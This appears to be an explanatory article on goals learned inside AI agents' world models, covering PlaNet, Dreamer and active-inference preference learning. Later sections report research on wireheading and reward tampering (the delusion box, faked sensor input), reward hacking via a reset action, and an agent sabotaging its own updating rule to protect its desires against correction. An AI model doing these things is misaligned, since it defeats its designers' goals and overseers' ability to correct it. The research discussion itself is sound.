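# Goals learned inside an agent's own world model, and whether they stay tied to the environment they came from

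## How an agent can hold goals in its own world model

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, called its environment, and chooses an action. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, gets its observations from a bumper and perhaps a camera, and its actions are commands to its wheels. Some agents also learn to predict what will follow from their actions, and choose by comparing the predictions. To compare them, an agent needs a ranking of possible futures, and that ranking contains its goals. The agent often learns both the predictions and the ranking in one place and with one body, so anyone who builds or assesses it has to find out how much of the ranking still holds elsewhere.

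The usual formal description is the Markov decision process, which *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) sets out in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. The process has a set of actions and a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment. The dynamics, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), give the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to a state or an action, and a discount factor, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent has to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible on average.

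For example, a robot might be in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charger in cell 5. It can move one cell left or right, but pushing against an end wall leaves it where it is. A table of ten entries, one for each combination of cell and action, describes the complete dynamics. A designer who wants the robot to charge might give it a reward of 1 for every step that ends in cell 5 and 0 for every other step.

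### From observations to a world model

The robot receives observations, such as camera images, rather than the number of its cell. Most of the thousands of pixel values in an image have no bearing on where the robot is, so it compresses its observations into a latent state, an internal description that keeps what matters for prediction. The latent state usually depends on the history of observations and actions, because one observation may not be enough. If the robot had only a bumper, for example, it would read "no contact" in cells 2, 3 and 4, and could tell them apart only by using a record of its recent moves.

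A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what will follow from its actions. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, define it by that function rather than by its architecture. Given the history so far and a candidate sequence of actions, it predicts how the relevant aspects of the environment will develop over some number of steps. It may also draw the predicted scene, but it doesn't have to. The model contains an estimate of the environment's dynamics, called the learned dynamics, which may be wrong.

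For Oh, the main advantage of a world model is that it separates how the world works from what to do in it. If somebody moves the charger from cell 5 to cell 1, an agent that has learned only a policy must learn a new one. An agent with a world model needs only a new way of scoring, because the ten entries of the corridor's dynamics stay the same. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives further reasons to use world models in robotics: imagined trials use fewer resources than real ones, the robot can test a sequence of actions before committing to it, and what it learns about objects and scenes may carry over to other tasks and bodies.

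### One turn of the cycle

PlaNet, short for Deep Planning Network, is a clear example of an agent with a learned world model. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues built it to control simulated bodies from camera images (*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, 2018). It is now old, but its successors keep much of its design. An encoder, q(sₜ | o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁), infers the current latent state from the history. A transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the next latent state. A reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), predicts the reward for a latent state. An observation model, p(oₜ | sₜ), reconstructs the camera image. It helps train the other parts, but the agent does not use it to choose actions.

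If the corridor robot is in cell 3 and all these parts are accurate, the encoder turns the image into the latent state that stands for cell 3. The planner, the procedure that tries out action sequences inside the model, then looks four steps ahead, which gives 16 possible sequences. For each sequence, the transition model predicts the successive states, the reward model scores them, and the planner adds up the scores. Moving right four times leads through cells 4, 5, 5 and 5 and earns 3. Moving right, right, left, right also ends on the charger but earns only 2, because one step is spent away from it. Ten of the 16 sequences never reach cell 5 and earn nothing. The planner picks the best sequence, the robot carries out only its first move, and the planner searches again when a new image arrives. In symbols, the planner maximises the sum of E[r(sₜ₊ₖ)] for k from 1 to H, where H is the planning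 horizon.

PlaNet's actions are vectors of continuous numbers, so it cannot list every action sequence. Instead, it uses the cross-entropy method. It samples many sequences, keeps those that score best, and samples again around them. After several rounds, it takes the first action of the average sequence.

The agent alternates between acting and learning. It first takes random actions for a few episodes and trains its components on the results. It then plans with the partly trained components, adding a little noise so that it tries new things. It stores what happened and trains again. The training objective penalises errors in the reconstructed images and predicted rewards, as well as the distance between the latent state the transition model predicted and the one the encoder infers after the observation arrives. Because the agent collects its own data, the data cover only the places it has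 visited. If the corridor robot never reached cell 5 in its early episodes, its reward model would have no example of a reward of 1 to learn from.

### Where the preference sits

During training, PlaNet receives the designer's reward as a number from the environment. When it chooses an action, it adds up only the rewards that its reward model predicts. A preference is this kind of score over predicted states or observations, which the planner tries to satisfy. A goal is a state or set of states that the preference ranks high and the planner aims for. PlaNet's preference is stored in the weights of its reward model. Although a person wrote the original reward function, this preference is a learned estimate computed from latent states.

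Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use PlaNet to illustrate planning towards internally represented goals, meaning consistently selecting behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. PlaNet qualifies if its reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, but they consider it unclear which representations it learned. They also point out that when prediction and scoring are separate, a better transition model can make matters worse if the reward model is systematically biased, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, a corridor robot whose reward model mistakenly favours cell 1 is nearly harmless as long as its predictions are too poor to get it there.

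The Dreamer agents descend from PlaNet but spread the preference across more parts of the agent. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports results for DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. DreamerV3 keeps the encoder, the transition model and the reward predictor, but it does not search when it acts. Instead, it has two more networks that learn from imagined sequences of 16 steps. A critic estimates the total discounted reward to come from a latent state, and an actor learns to choose actions that lead to high estimates. The corridor example shows why the critic helps. A planner that looks only three steps ahead from cell 1 cannot reach cell 5, so all its plans score 0. If a critic has learned a high value for cell 4, the plan that goes right scores higher than the others.

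The agent is harder to inspect because the preference now exists in three places: the reward predictor, the critic and the actor. Editing the reward predictor alone doesn't change the robot's behaviour until the critic and the actor have trained on the new scores.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent whose world model is trained before any reward is introduced. The researchers first trained the model on video, some of it with recorded actions. They then added outputs that predict actions and rewards for a given task, and designed the network so that the task affects those outputs but does not directly affect the predicted future. Finally, they trained the policy inside the model. Using only recorded play for training, the agent learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000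 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 separates dynamics from preference more than DreamerV3 does, because DreamerV3 trains its encoder, dynamics and reward predictor together on one objective, so the reward can influence what the latent state retains.

In 2026, engineers use world models to plan, to train and evaluate policies in imagination, and to check a robot's actions as it carries them out. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that Foxconn is applying GR00T 2, an NVIDIA model that couples prediction with action generation, to server manufacturing. Siemens is evaluating the model for industrial uses, and Nexuni is testing it on laundry. Researchers also still use the Dreamer design. *Dream to Remember* (2026) uses a DreamerV2 world model to rehearse earlier tasks in imagination so that a robot's policy doesn't forget them.

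### Goals from a designer and preferences from experience

In PlaNet and Dreamer, the standard of success comes from outside the agent, though the reward model may learn it badly. Active inference, a framework that expresses an agent's preferences as the observations or states it expects to bring about, allows the standard to come from the agent itself. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) argue in *Active inference* that whether an outcome is rewarding depends on the agent and not on the environment, so it may differ between two agents in the same environment, or for one agent at different times. Reward is then another kind of observation, about which an agent may or may not have a preference.

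In active inference, an agent's preference is a probability distribution over states or observations. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) note in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that this distribution sets the agent's goal in a given environment, and that the literature has largely neglected how to specify it. The agent plans using expected free energy, a score that combines satisfying the preference with gaining information. The softmax function turns a reward into a preference distribution by making each outcome's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. If cell 5 has a reward of 1 and the other four cells have 0, cell 5 gets a probability of about 0.40 and each other cell about 0.15. This conversion does not preserve behaviour exactly. If the charger is in cell 5, a robot that maximises reward will stay there all day, whereas one that matches the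 distribution should spend about two fifths of its time there.

A designer can fill in the distribution by hand, which is another way of writing a goal from outside, or the agent can form it from its own interaction. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) used a Dreamer-type world model and let the agent build up preferences from the latent states it visited, without reward. A corridor robot that happened to spend its first days around cell 2 might come to prefer cell 2, whether or not the charger is there. Other agents set themselves goals to practise on. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reserves the word "autotelic" for agents that generate both their goals and their learning signals. Goals formed in these ways differ from those a designer writes, but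 a person still influences them by choosing the learning rule, the sensors and the place where the agent learns.

An agent's body also affects the latent states over which it learns goals. Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI Agents*, count on-screen avatars and smart glasses as embodied, along with robots. For goals, it is more useful to call an agent embodied only if it has a body with particular sensors and actions and gets its own experience through them. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) states that the latent state of a robot that handles objects has to capture which actions change the scene, as well as how the scene looks. Two robots in the same corridor, one with a camera and wheels and the other with a bumper and legs, may therefore end up with different latent states for the same cell. A preference learned over one robot's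 latent states does not automatically have a meaning in the other's.

### Three questions about a learned goal

When the environment changes, the robot's behavior depends on what its reward model learned to score highly. Suppose somebody moves the charger to cell 2 overnight, while the robot's body and way of moving stay the same. If the reward model attached its high score to the position, the robot drives to the empty cell 5 and stays there, but if it attached the score to the sight of the charger, the robot may find it. Training could not have distinguished these two preferences, because the charger was always in cell 5. If somebody removes the charger altogether, a preference for the sight of it no longer refers to anything in the environment.

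When the dynamics or its available actions change, an agent may keep a preference it can no longer satisfy. If the charger stays in cell 5 but the robot loses the ability to move right, the preference is intact and the charger still exists, but no sequence of the remaining actions leads there from cells 1 to 4. A closed door between cells 3 and 4 has the same effect on a robot that starts to the left of it. Reachability is whether, and in how many steps, an agent can get from one state to another with the actions it has. If the robot's wheels slip on every other push, the charger is still reachable but takes roughly twice as many steps, and an agent with outdated learned dynamics will keep predicting that it will arrive earlier than it does.

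A preference can lose its meaning when the agent's model is retrained, even if the corridor and the robot's body stay the same. Suppose engineers retrain the encoder, perhaps on more images, and the code that used to stand for cell 5 now stands for cell 2. A reward model left over from the old version still gives that code a score of 1, so the robot drives to cell 2. The encoder and the reward model each work as trained, but they no longer match the same codes to the same cells. To an onlooker, this looks like an ordinary mistake about where the charger is. Retraining the reward model along with the encoder fixes the problem, if somebody has kept rewarded examples to train it on. It doesn't help if the new model can't represent the old goal. For example, if the new model merges cells 4 and 5 into a single latent state, no score over latent states can separate the charger from the cell next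 to it.

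## Choosing what the goal is defined over

An agent's builder first has to decide what the agent's preference should score. In the corridor, it could score camera images, so that the robot tries to see the charger. It could score latent states, so that the robot tries to be in the state its encoder assigns to cell 5. Or the builder could supply a reward during training and let the robot seek whatever its reward model predicts will be rewarding, as PlaNet does.

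These robots all drive to the charger as long as nothing changes, but they fail in different ways when something does. A preference over images ties the goal to the sensor, so a photograph of the charger taped over the lens satisfies it as well as the charger does. A preference over latent states ties the goal to the agent's own description of its situation. This is true whether the agent forms the preference by counting the states it visits or the builder defines it as distance to the latent code of a goal image. The photograph may not fool such a robot, but an error in the description can. A preference learned from reward ties the goal to whatever accompanied reward in training, which may include the device that delivers the reward. If the reward model scores latent states, as PlaNet's does, errors in those states also affect the learned preference.

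### Expected free energy over outcomes and over states

In active inference, the builder has to make this choice openly, because the preference distribution appears in the score that the planner minimises. For a plan π and one future time step, the expected free energy with preferences over outcomes (that is, observations) is

G(π) = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P*(o)] + E[H(P(o | s))]

Here Q(o | π) is the distribution of observations the agent predicts under the plan, and P*(o) is the distribution it prefers. The risk term is KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages ln(Q/P*) over the predicted outcomes and equals 0 when prediction and preference match. The ambiguity term averages the entropy H, a measure of unpredictability, over the states the plan leads to. It is high when the agent could not predict its sensor readings even if it knew where it was. If random glare hits the camera in cell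 3, plans that linger there score worse. The planner adds up G over the steps of a plan and favours plans with low totals.

With preferences over states, only the risk changes:

G(π) = KL[Q(s | π) ‖ P*(s)] + E[H(P(o | s))]

Defining the goal over outcomes instead of states takes only a small change in code, but it can change the goal a lot. As *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) explains, the version over outcomes multiplies the predicted state probabilities by a matrix A, which holds P(o | s), before comparing the result with the preference. If the corridor robot has only a bumper and prefers the reading "contact", cell 1 meets its goal as well as cell 5 does. If it prefers the state "cell 5", contact in cell 1 doesn't meet the goal, provided the robot can work out from its recent moves which end it has reached.

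An agent that is still learning its model subtracts two more terms from a plan's score, which Torresan and colleagues call novelty terms. These terms measure how much the agent expects to revise its estimates of how states produce observations and how actions change states. Plans from which the agent expects to learn more therefore get a lower, better score.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, worked out how the two versions relate. The version over outcomes equals

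G(π) = −E[KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))] − E[ln P*(o)]

The first part is the information gain, which is how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about the state. The second part rewards outcomes the agent prefers. If the same matrix A links the preferred states to the preferred observations, the score over states is never lower than the score over outcomes. Matching states is stricter than matching outcomes because different states can produce the same observations.

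A builder can't always translate a preference over observations into one over states. In an example from Champion and colleagues, a sensor tells two states apart with 60% accuracy, and the builder wants the reading for the first state to appear with probability 0.8. Solving for the matching preference over states gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1, because no mixture of the two states can produce that reading more than 60% of the time. A builder who needs both forms to agree should write the preference over states and derive the one over observations from it.

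*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) adds a factor β to the softmax conversion of rewards into preferences, so that a state's probability is proportional to exp(βR(s)). A larger β makes the agent prefer rewarding states more strongly. With β = 5, the charger's cell gets a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.40. As β grows without limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also earns the most expected reward. However, in this limit the standard way of choosing actions is optimal only when the agent plans one step ahead. Longer horizons require a recursive version, which assumes that the agent will keep choosing well after each step. Both results assume that the agent already knows the dynamics.

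Nuijten and van de Laar (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, show that planning based on expected free energy can use the same type of inference as perception if the designer adds suitable information-seeking terms to the model.

### Soft, hard and intermediate goals

The form of a preference matters, as well as what it is defined over. In their grid-world comparison, Torresan and colleagues defined all preferences over states. A hard goal puts nearly all the probability on one tile, whereas a soft goal spreads it according to distance from that tile. With either kind of goal, an agent has one preference for the whole episode or a separate one for each step, which sets intermediate goals along a route, so there are four types of agent. Each had to cross a 3×3 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right in four moves. The agents could see which tile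 they were on, but they had to learn what their actions did. Six of the 256 possible plans reach the goal. The researchers trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes.

With hard intermediate goals, all ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth on. With soft intermediate goals, the agents took about 17 episodes to learn the task, and their success rate still occasionally dipped below 100%. The agents with a single goal did worse. Their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50, recovered, and then stayed at 60% or more in most episodes. Over the whole run, the single-goal agents spent 15% of their time on the goal tile when the goal was soft and 14.2% when it was hard. The maximum is 20%, because an agent can reach the tile only on the last of an episode's five steps.

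The best performers learned less about the grid. They settled on one of the six routes, and their estimates of what the actions do elsewhere remained poor. Agents with a single goal found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a route, but they did not test this.

The lapses of the single-goal agents come from the way risk treats uncertainty. In the corridor, suppose the preference gives cell 5 a probability of 0.96 and every other cell 0.01, and the robot starts in cell 1. It knows the plan of four moves to the right well, so it predicts cells 2, 3, 4 and 5 with certainty. The risk is about 4.6 for each of the first three steps and almost 0 for the last, or 13.9 in total. For a plan it has never tried, the robot might predict all five cells with equal probability at every step. The risk is then about 2.1 per step, or 8.3 in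 total, which is lower than for the correct plan. If the builder instead gives the robot a separate preference for each step, with 0.96 on cells 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn, the total risk of the correct plan falls to about 0.16.

Another part of the agents' calculation penalises plans with such uncertain predictions, but the penalty did not always outweigh the effect. The effect also makes an agent try neglected plans and learn their outcomes. An agent given one distant goal is therefore likely to explore somewhat more than the novelty terms alone would produce.

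### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what an agent does if it can control its own inputs. The paper's delusion box is a hypothetical device between the world and the agent's sensors. Every action has two parts, a command to the world and a small program d for the box. The world produces an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives d(oᵉ). At first, d passes observations through unchanged.

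Suppose the observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent plans to collect as much of it as possible. The best program for the box then always shows a reward of 1. The agent may not be sure it has such a box, so let p be the probability it assigns to having one, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has a box but leaves it alone. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least p per step. Not using it gives at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), on the generous assumption that a world without a box always gives a reward of 1. The agent will therefore use the box if p > 1/(2 − r̄). With r̄ = 0.5, being more than two-thirds sure is enough.

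An agent whose goal is defined by its observations, such as an image of the charger, has the box display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. An agent that tries to predict its observations correctly has the box display something predictable. Both agents then stop observing the world, while the reward-seeking agent can fake its reward and still observe everything else. Of the four agents Ring and Orseau consider, only the one that tries to learn as much as possible avoids using the box constantly, because a program it wrote for the box can't teach it anything about the world outside.

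These agents are idealised planners with unlimited computing power, and most of the arguments about them are informal. In these arguments, the problem follows from the goal alone, so a more capable planner would still have it. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can overwrite the agent's program. An agent that has fixed its reward at 1 then has only its program left to protect. They argue that, in a simplified case, the optimal reward-seeking agent acts exactly like an agent built only to survive.

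Everitt and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent has less to gain from faking sensor data if it shares its sensors with the reward function, because it needs the observations to act. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that camera and still see where it is going. A separate reward sensor therefore removes a deterrent to faking, even though it may look like a safeguard.

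### A utility function over the learned model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed basing the goal on the agent's model of what causes its observations. The preference here is a utility function, which assigns a number to each history, and the agent maximises the expected total.

The agent begins with a training phase in which it learns a model. Among the possible programs that could describe the environment, it picks the one that best explains its actions and observations, with shorter programs favoured. The designer cannot know beforehand which variables this model will contain, so the goal starts as a specification, such as a description or a set of pictures. An algorithm then matches the specification to a variable in the model. From that point on, the agent computes utility as

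u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

where h is its history of actions and observations, q is the model, and z is one possible sequence of the model's hidden states. In words, the agent works out how probable each hidden situation is, given everything it has done and seen, and averages the utility over them.

In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three on/off variables, s, r and v. They usually run through a fixed cycle of seven combinations, but on 1% of steps s takes the opposite value. The agent sees s and v, and gets a utility of 1 whenever its guess matches r, which it can't see. It can also overwrite its own observations. During training, it discovers that when it stops overwriting, the cycle is usually at the point it would have reached anyway, so the cycle must be continuing outside its observations. It therefore learns a model with variables for the environment and a separate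 rule for the overwriting. This model predicts that overwriting would hide the random changes, worsen the agent's guesses and lower its utility, so the agent doesn't do it.

In the second example, the agent has to predict a variable that can change only at every fourth step. Its average reward per step is 0.875 if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it keeps overwriting.

In both examples the agent earns utility by guessing well, so blindness immediately lowers its utility. Hibbard concedes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model has no such reason to keep observing. Even there, the agent gains nothing by faking its observations. A corridor robot that prefers to be in cell 5 has no reason to tape the photograph over its lens if its planner predicts that doing so will leave it in cell 2.

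This protection depends on the model representing the photograph and the charger differently. Hibbard's agent practised with its delusion box during training, but an encoder that has never received such a photograph may give it the same latent state as the charger. A preference over latent states then fails just as a preference over images does.

### When the model is wrong or the goal matches nothing in it

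In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that the proposal needs an accurate model, but replies that an inaccurate one causes simpler and more serious failures anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This answers the objection for large errors that show up quickly, but it is less convincing for a model that predicts most things well and leaves out the one detail the goal depends on.

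Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, found such a case in a driving simulator. Their agent had a Dreamer-type world model and chose actions by active inference. The researchers fitted its preference to the latent states of expert driving on clear roads, so that the agent would seek similar states. However, the fitted preference rated states with an obstacle ahead above clear ones. The researchers then explicitly lowered the rating of states with obstacles. The corrected preference ranked observed states correctly, but the agent still avoided none of the obstacles.

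The remaining problem was that obstacles became harder to detect in imagined states, which are the only states the planner compares. A detector trained to read obstacles from the latent state scored 0.85 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on states inferred from actual camera images. Its score fell to 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after 15.

The agent also had five predictors, and their disagreement was meant to show when the agent was unsure. This disagreement scored 0.52 as an obstacle detector, close to guessing, because all five predictors lost the obstacle in the same way. When the researchers gave the system the obstacles' coordinates from the simulator and special routines for steering around them, it avoided 28 out of 28.

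The study covers one trained model and a few routes. Some of the decline may also come from the detector, which the researchers trained on observed states rather than imagined ones. Even so, it is useful for builders to check that a preference over latent states ranks imagined states correctly, because those are the states the planner scores.

Hibbard notes that the specification may also match no variable in the learned model, or several, in which case the agent fails or has to keep learning in case a match appears. The utility function "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and his health. Hibbard expects designers of agents for the physical world to know enough about it to write workable specifications, but he assumes a matching algorithm without describing one. The proposal therefore moves much of the difficulty of stating a goal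 into the matching step.

Everitt and colleagues analyse a version of the proposal in which the reward function takes as input the agent's belief state, its internal summary of what it has seen and done. They conclude that this prevents tampering with observations only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can collect reward by getting into belief states that the function scores incorrectly. The beliefs also have to contain the relevant facts. Training a model to predict observations doesn't encourage it to represent whether the task is done unless some future observation would reveal it. Replacing the model while keeping the old reward function can also change what the agent pursues, as with the retrained encoder in the corridor.

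### Desires attached to concepts in the model

An agent that learns its preference from reward might pursue the reward signal itself. Researchers call this wireheading, after rats that neglected food to press a bar that sent current into their brains' reward centres. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a special case of reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, the reward function measures what its designer built it to measure, but that measure is a poor match for the real aim, whereas in wireheading the agent interferes with the measurement.

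In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes argues that a model-based learner generally pursues something other than its reward signal. Byrnes divides the learner into a planner and a simple updating rule. The planner uses a world model and desires, which are scores attached to concepts in that model. When the agent receives more or less reward than it predicted, the rule changes the scores of the concepts that were active at the time, regardless of what those concepts mean. As in PlaNet, the planner relies on learned scores because it can't use the reward function to evaluate an imagined future.

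On this account, the agent comes to want the reward signal only if its model contains a concept of that signal and the updating rule gives the concept credit. Byrnes offers reasons why this may not happen. If the rule mainly credits what came just before an unexpected reward, the signal comes too late to get credit. And once the agent predicts a reward well, the rule has no error left to correct. For example, a child learns early that candy predicts a certain reward. If the child finds out years later that certain signals in the brain predict the same reward, those signals don't become desirable, because candy already predicts that reward.

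Byrnes therefore expects at most a weak drive, in which the agent likes reward but also cares about other things. A robot whose operator rewards it by remote control might or might not want to seize the remote. This is compatible with Ring and Orseau's result because their agent maximises future reward by definition, whereas Byrnes describes an agent whose desires were formed by past rewards. Whether a builder should worry about the delusion box depends on which of these agents the planner resembles.

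The builder can also have a problem if the agent finds the shortcut before it learns the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents three "needs" that they could relieve by exploring, picking up a key and opening a door. Relieving a need earned a reward on top of the reward for finishing the task. The agents also had an action that reset all three needs. The total strength of the needs, D, was the sum of their squares, and the added reward for each step was D before the step minus D after it. Over a whole episode, these added rewards sum to the starting D minus the final D, so they can't total more than the starting value of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

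In all 200 sampled layouts of each of two tasks, at least one way of solving the task earned more than that. An agent that maximised its reward would therefore press reset once or twice and still finish the task. In practice, agents with the reset action solved the main task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Their behaviour stayed close to random. In one set-up, a penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

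These agents had no world model, so the experiment doesn't test Byrnes's account directly. It does show that a builder can't rule out tampering by proving that the best possible policy would complete the task, because the agent may never learn that policy.

Byrnes is more worried that an agent will tamper with the updating rule itself. An agent that understands its own design may realise that the rule can rewrite its desires, and most desires are easier to fulfil if they stay as they are. Byrnes expects such an agent to sabotage the rule by default. It might not if it came to value the rule's continued operation, which is one aspect of corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it. If engineers could read the world model well enough, they could find the concept of the reward signal and hold its score at neutral, or give a high score to the concept of the updating rule continuing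 undisturbed.

Byrnes also suggests placing a few dozen assessments, such as how likely a plan is to lead to eating, between the concepts and the preference. The updating rule would adjust these assessments, and a short, readable formula would combine them into a score. An operator could then change the agent's goal immediately by changing the formula, although Byrnes leaves open which assessments an artificial agent should have and how to train them.

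## Letting the agent learn preferences from experience

The updating rule that Byrnes describes needs a reward. An agent can also form a preference without one, by recording which states it visits and preferring the ones it visits often. Active inference makes this easy, because a preference there is already a probability distribution, which the agent can estimate by counting its visits to each state.

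### Counting visits

Suppose the corridor robot keeps a count for each cell, d₁ to d₅, and all the counts start at 1. Whenever it visits a cell, it adds α, the learning rate, to that cell's count. Its preference for cell i is that cell's share of the total:

P*(i) = dᵢ / (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅)

Every cell starts with a preference of 0.2, so the robot favours none of them. Let α be 1, and suppose the robot runs two episodes of five steps each, starting in cell 3 each time and alternating between left and right moves. Each episode takes it through cells 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, so after ten steps it has visited cell 2 six times and cell 3 four times.

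| Cell | Starting count | Visits | New count | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 5 (charger) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 |

The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible preference distributions. When all the counts are 1, every way of dividing the preference among the five cells is equally likely. As the counts grow, the Dirichlet distribution narrows around the shares in the last column, and the preference becomes more precise. The starting counts and the learning rate determine how fast this happens. The same ten steps would raise the preference for cell 2 only to 0.27 with α = 0.1, and only to 0.21 with α = 1 and starting counts of 100.

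The preference then affects where the robot goes next. If the robot is certain which cell a step leads to, the risk term of expected free energy for that step is −ln P*. Before the robot had counted anything, every four-step plan had a total risk of 6.4. After the ten steps, a plan that keeps moving between cells 2 and 3 has a risk of 3.7, while going to the charger and staying there has a risk of 10.8. The planner therefore favours cells 2 and 3, and each visit adds to their counts. After ten more steps of the same kind, the first plan's risk falls to 3.4 and the second's rises to 12.9.

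An urn behaves similarly if it starts with one ball of each of five colours and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The proportions eventually settle, but the early draws strongly influence where, so a second urn with the same starting balls will usually settle somewhere else. Two identical robots in identical corridors can likewise acquire different preferences because of their first few moves. A planner that always takes the best-scoring plan is more extreme than the urn because it stops visiting the rare cells altogether. The terms of expected free energy that favour learning can still lead it to other cells, but they weaken as it learns.

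This procedure makes the agent prefer familiar states, whether or not they are useful. In the table, the charger's cell has the same preference as cell 1, which is empty, because the robot has visited neither. A visit also counts the same whatever happens during it. If a jammed wheel keeps the robot in cell 1 for an hour, cell 1 gains an hour's worth of counts.

Old counts also make a preference slow to change. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025), which models people learning to control their own brain activity, notes that beliefs built from Dirichlet counts become more entrenched with experience unless the agent forgets, for instance by letting its counts decay. If the corridor robot had spent 1,000 steps in cells 2 and 3 in the same proportions, the count for cell 2 would be 601. If someone then moved the robot to cell 5 and kept it there, the count for cell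 5 would take 600 steps to catch up.

In active inference, agents usually use Dirichlet counts to learn where to find what they prefer, not to form preferences from the states they visit. As Da Costa and colleagues describe, a designer commonly fixes a preference over observations, such as a reading that means "charging", and the agent counts how often each state produces each observation. This learning fails if the agent often misjudges which state it is in, because it adds to the wrong counts. The same error would affect a preference formed from counts. For example, a robot that mistakes cell 3 for cell 2 would come to prefer cell 2 because of visits it never made. Torresan and colleagues, whose agents had fixed preferences, still listed learning preferences across different environments with a Dirichlet prior as future work in December 2025.

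### Hole-seeking and Frisbee-seeking agents

Sajid and colleagues tried the idea in their comparison of active inference with reinforcement learning. They used a version of FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid of ice. The grid had nine positions, one with a Frisbee and another with a hole. The agent moved up, down, left or right for up to 15 steps, and could not leave the Frisbee's position or the hole after reaching either. It observed its position and a score, which was positive at the Frisbee, negative in the hole and neutral elsewhere.

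When the Frisbee stayed in one place, an active inference agent averaged 99.9 points out of 100 if the researchers gave it a strong preference for the positive score and against the negative one. An agent that had no preferences and couldn't learn any averaged 50. It ended in the hole about as often as at the Frisbee, since finding either one reveals where the other is.

The researchers then removed the written preference and added learning in stages. An agent that learned only how states produce observations explored efficiently. Its first route never revisited a position, and it kept trying new routes afterwards.

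Next, the researchers let the agent learn preferences over outcomes, with every count starting at 1, while its knowledge of the lake stayed fixed. They ran this version ten times for each of two kinds of outcome. In one, the agent encountered the hole first. Because it could not get out, it observed the same outcome until its steps ran out, which added to the counts. It came to prefer the hole and went there in later episodes. In the other, the agent repeatedly ended up with the Frisbee and came to prefer that. The agent could still see the scores, but it could get used to a negative score as it could to any other outcome.

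Finally, the agent learned about the lake and its own preferences together. At first every position attracted the agent because it could learn something there. After five trials, it went straight to the hole. Its preferences also depended on the time step. It preferred safe ice for the first three steps and its final destination after that. Learned preferences can therefore describe a routine as well as a place.

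Sajid and colleagues consider the hole-seeking agent a success within active inference because it forms and maintains a consistent pattern of behaviour. They also argue that if an agent prefers outcomes it can achieve, those outcomes support its viability in that environment. They accept that such preferences are undesirable if someone wants the agent to solve a particular task.

The claim about viability is hard to accept for this experiment. The agent can reach the hole, and falling in does no lasting harm because the simulation returns the agent to the start for the next episode. A physical robot that fell into a hole might never get another episode, and its counts would not have shown the danger beforehand. Counting favours states that the agent can enter and finds hard to leave, which include traps as well as safe places.

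### How Pepper works

In 2021, Sajid and colleagues extended the method to agents that learn from images. They called the extended version Pepper, for preference learning mechanism, and built it on DreamerV2's code, replacing the actor network with a planner.

The first stage trains the world model. During this stage, the agent gets an internal reward for going where an ensemble of networks disagrees, which leads it to parts of the environment that it does not yet predict well. The researchers then permanently freeze the model's weights and set all the preference counts to 1.

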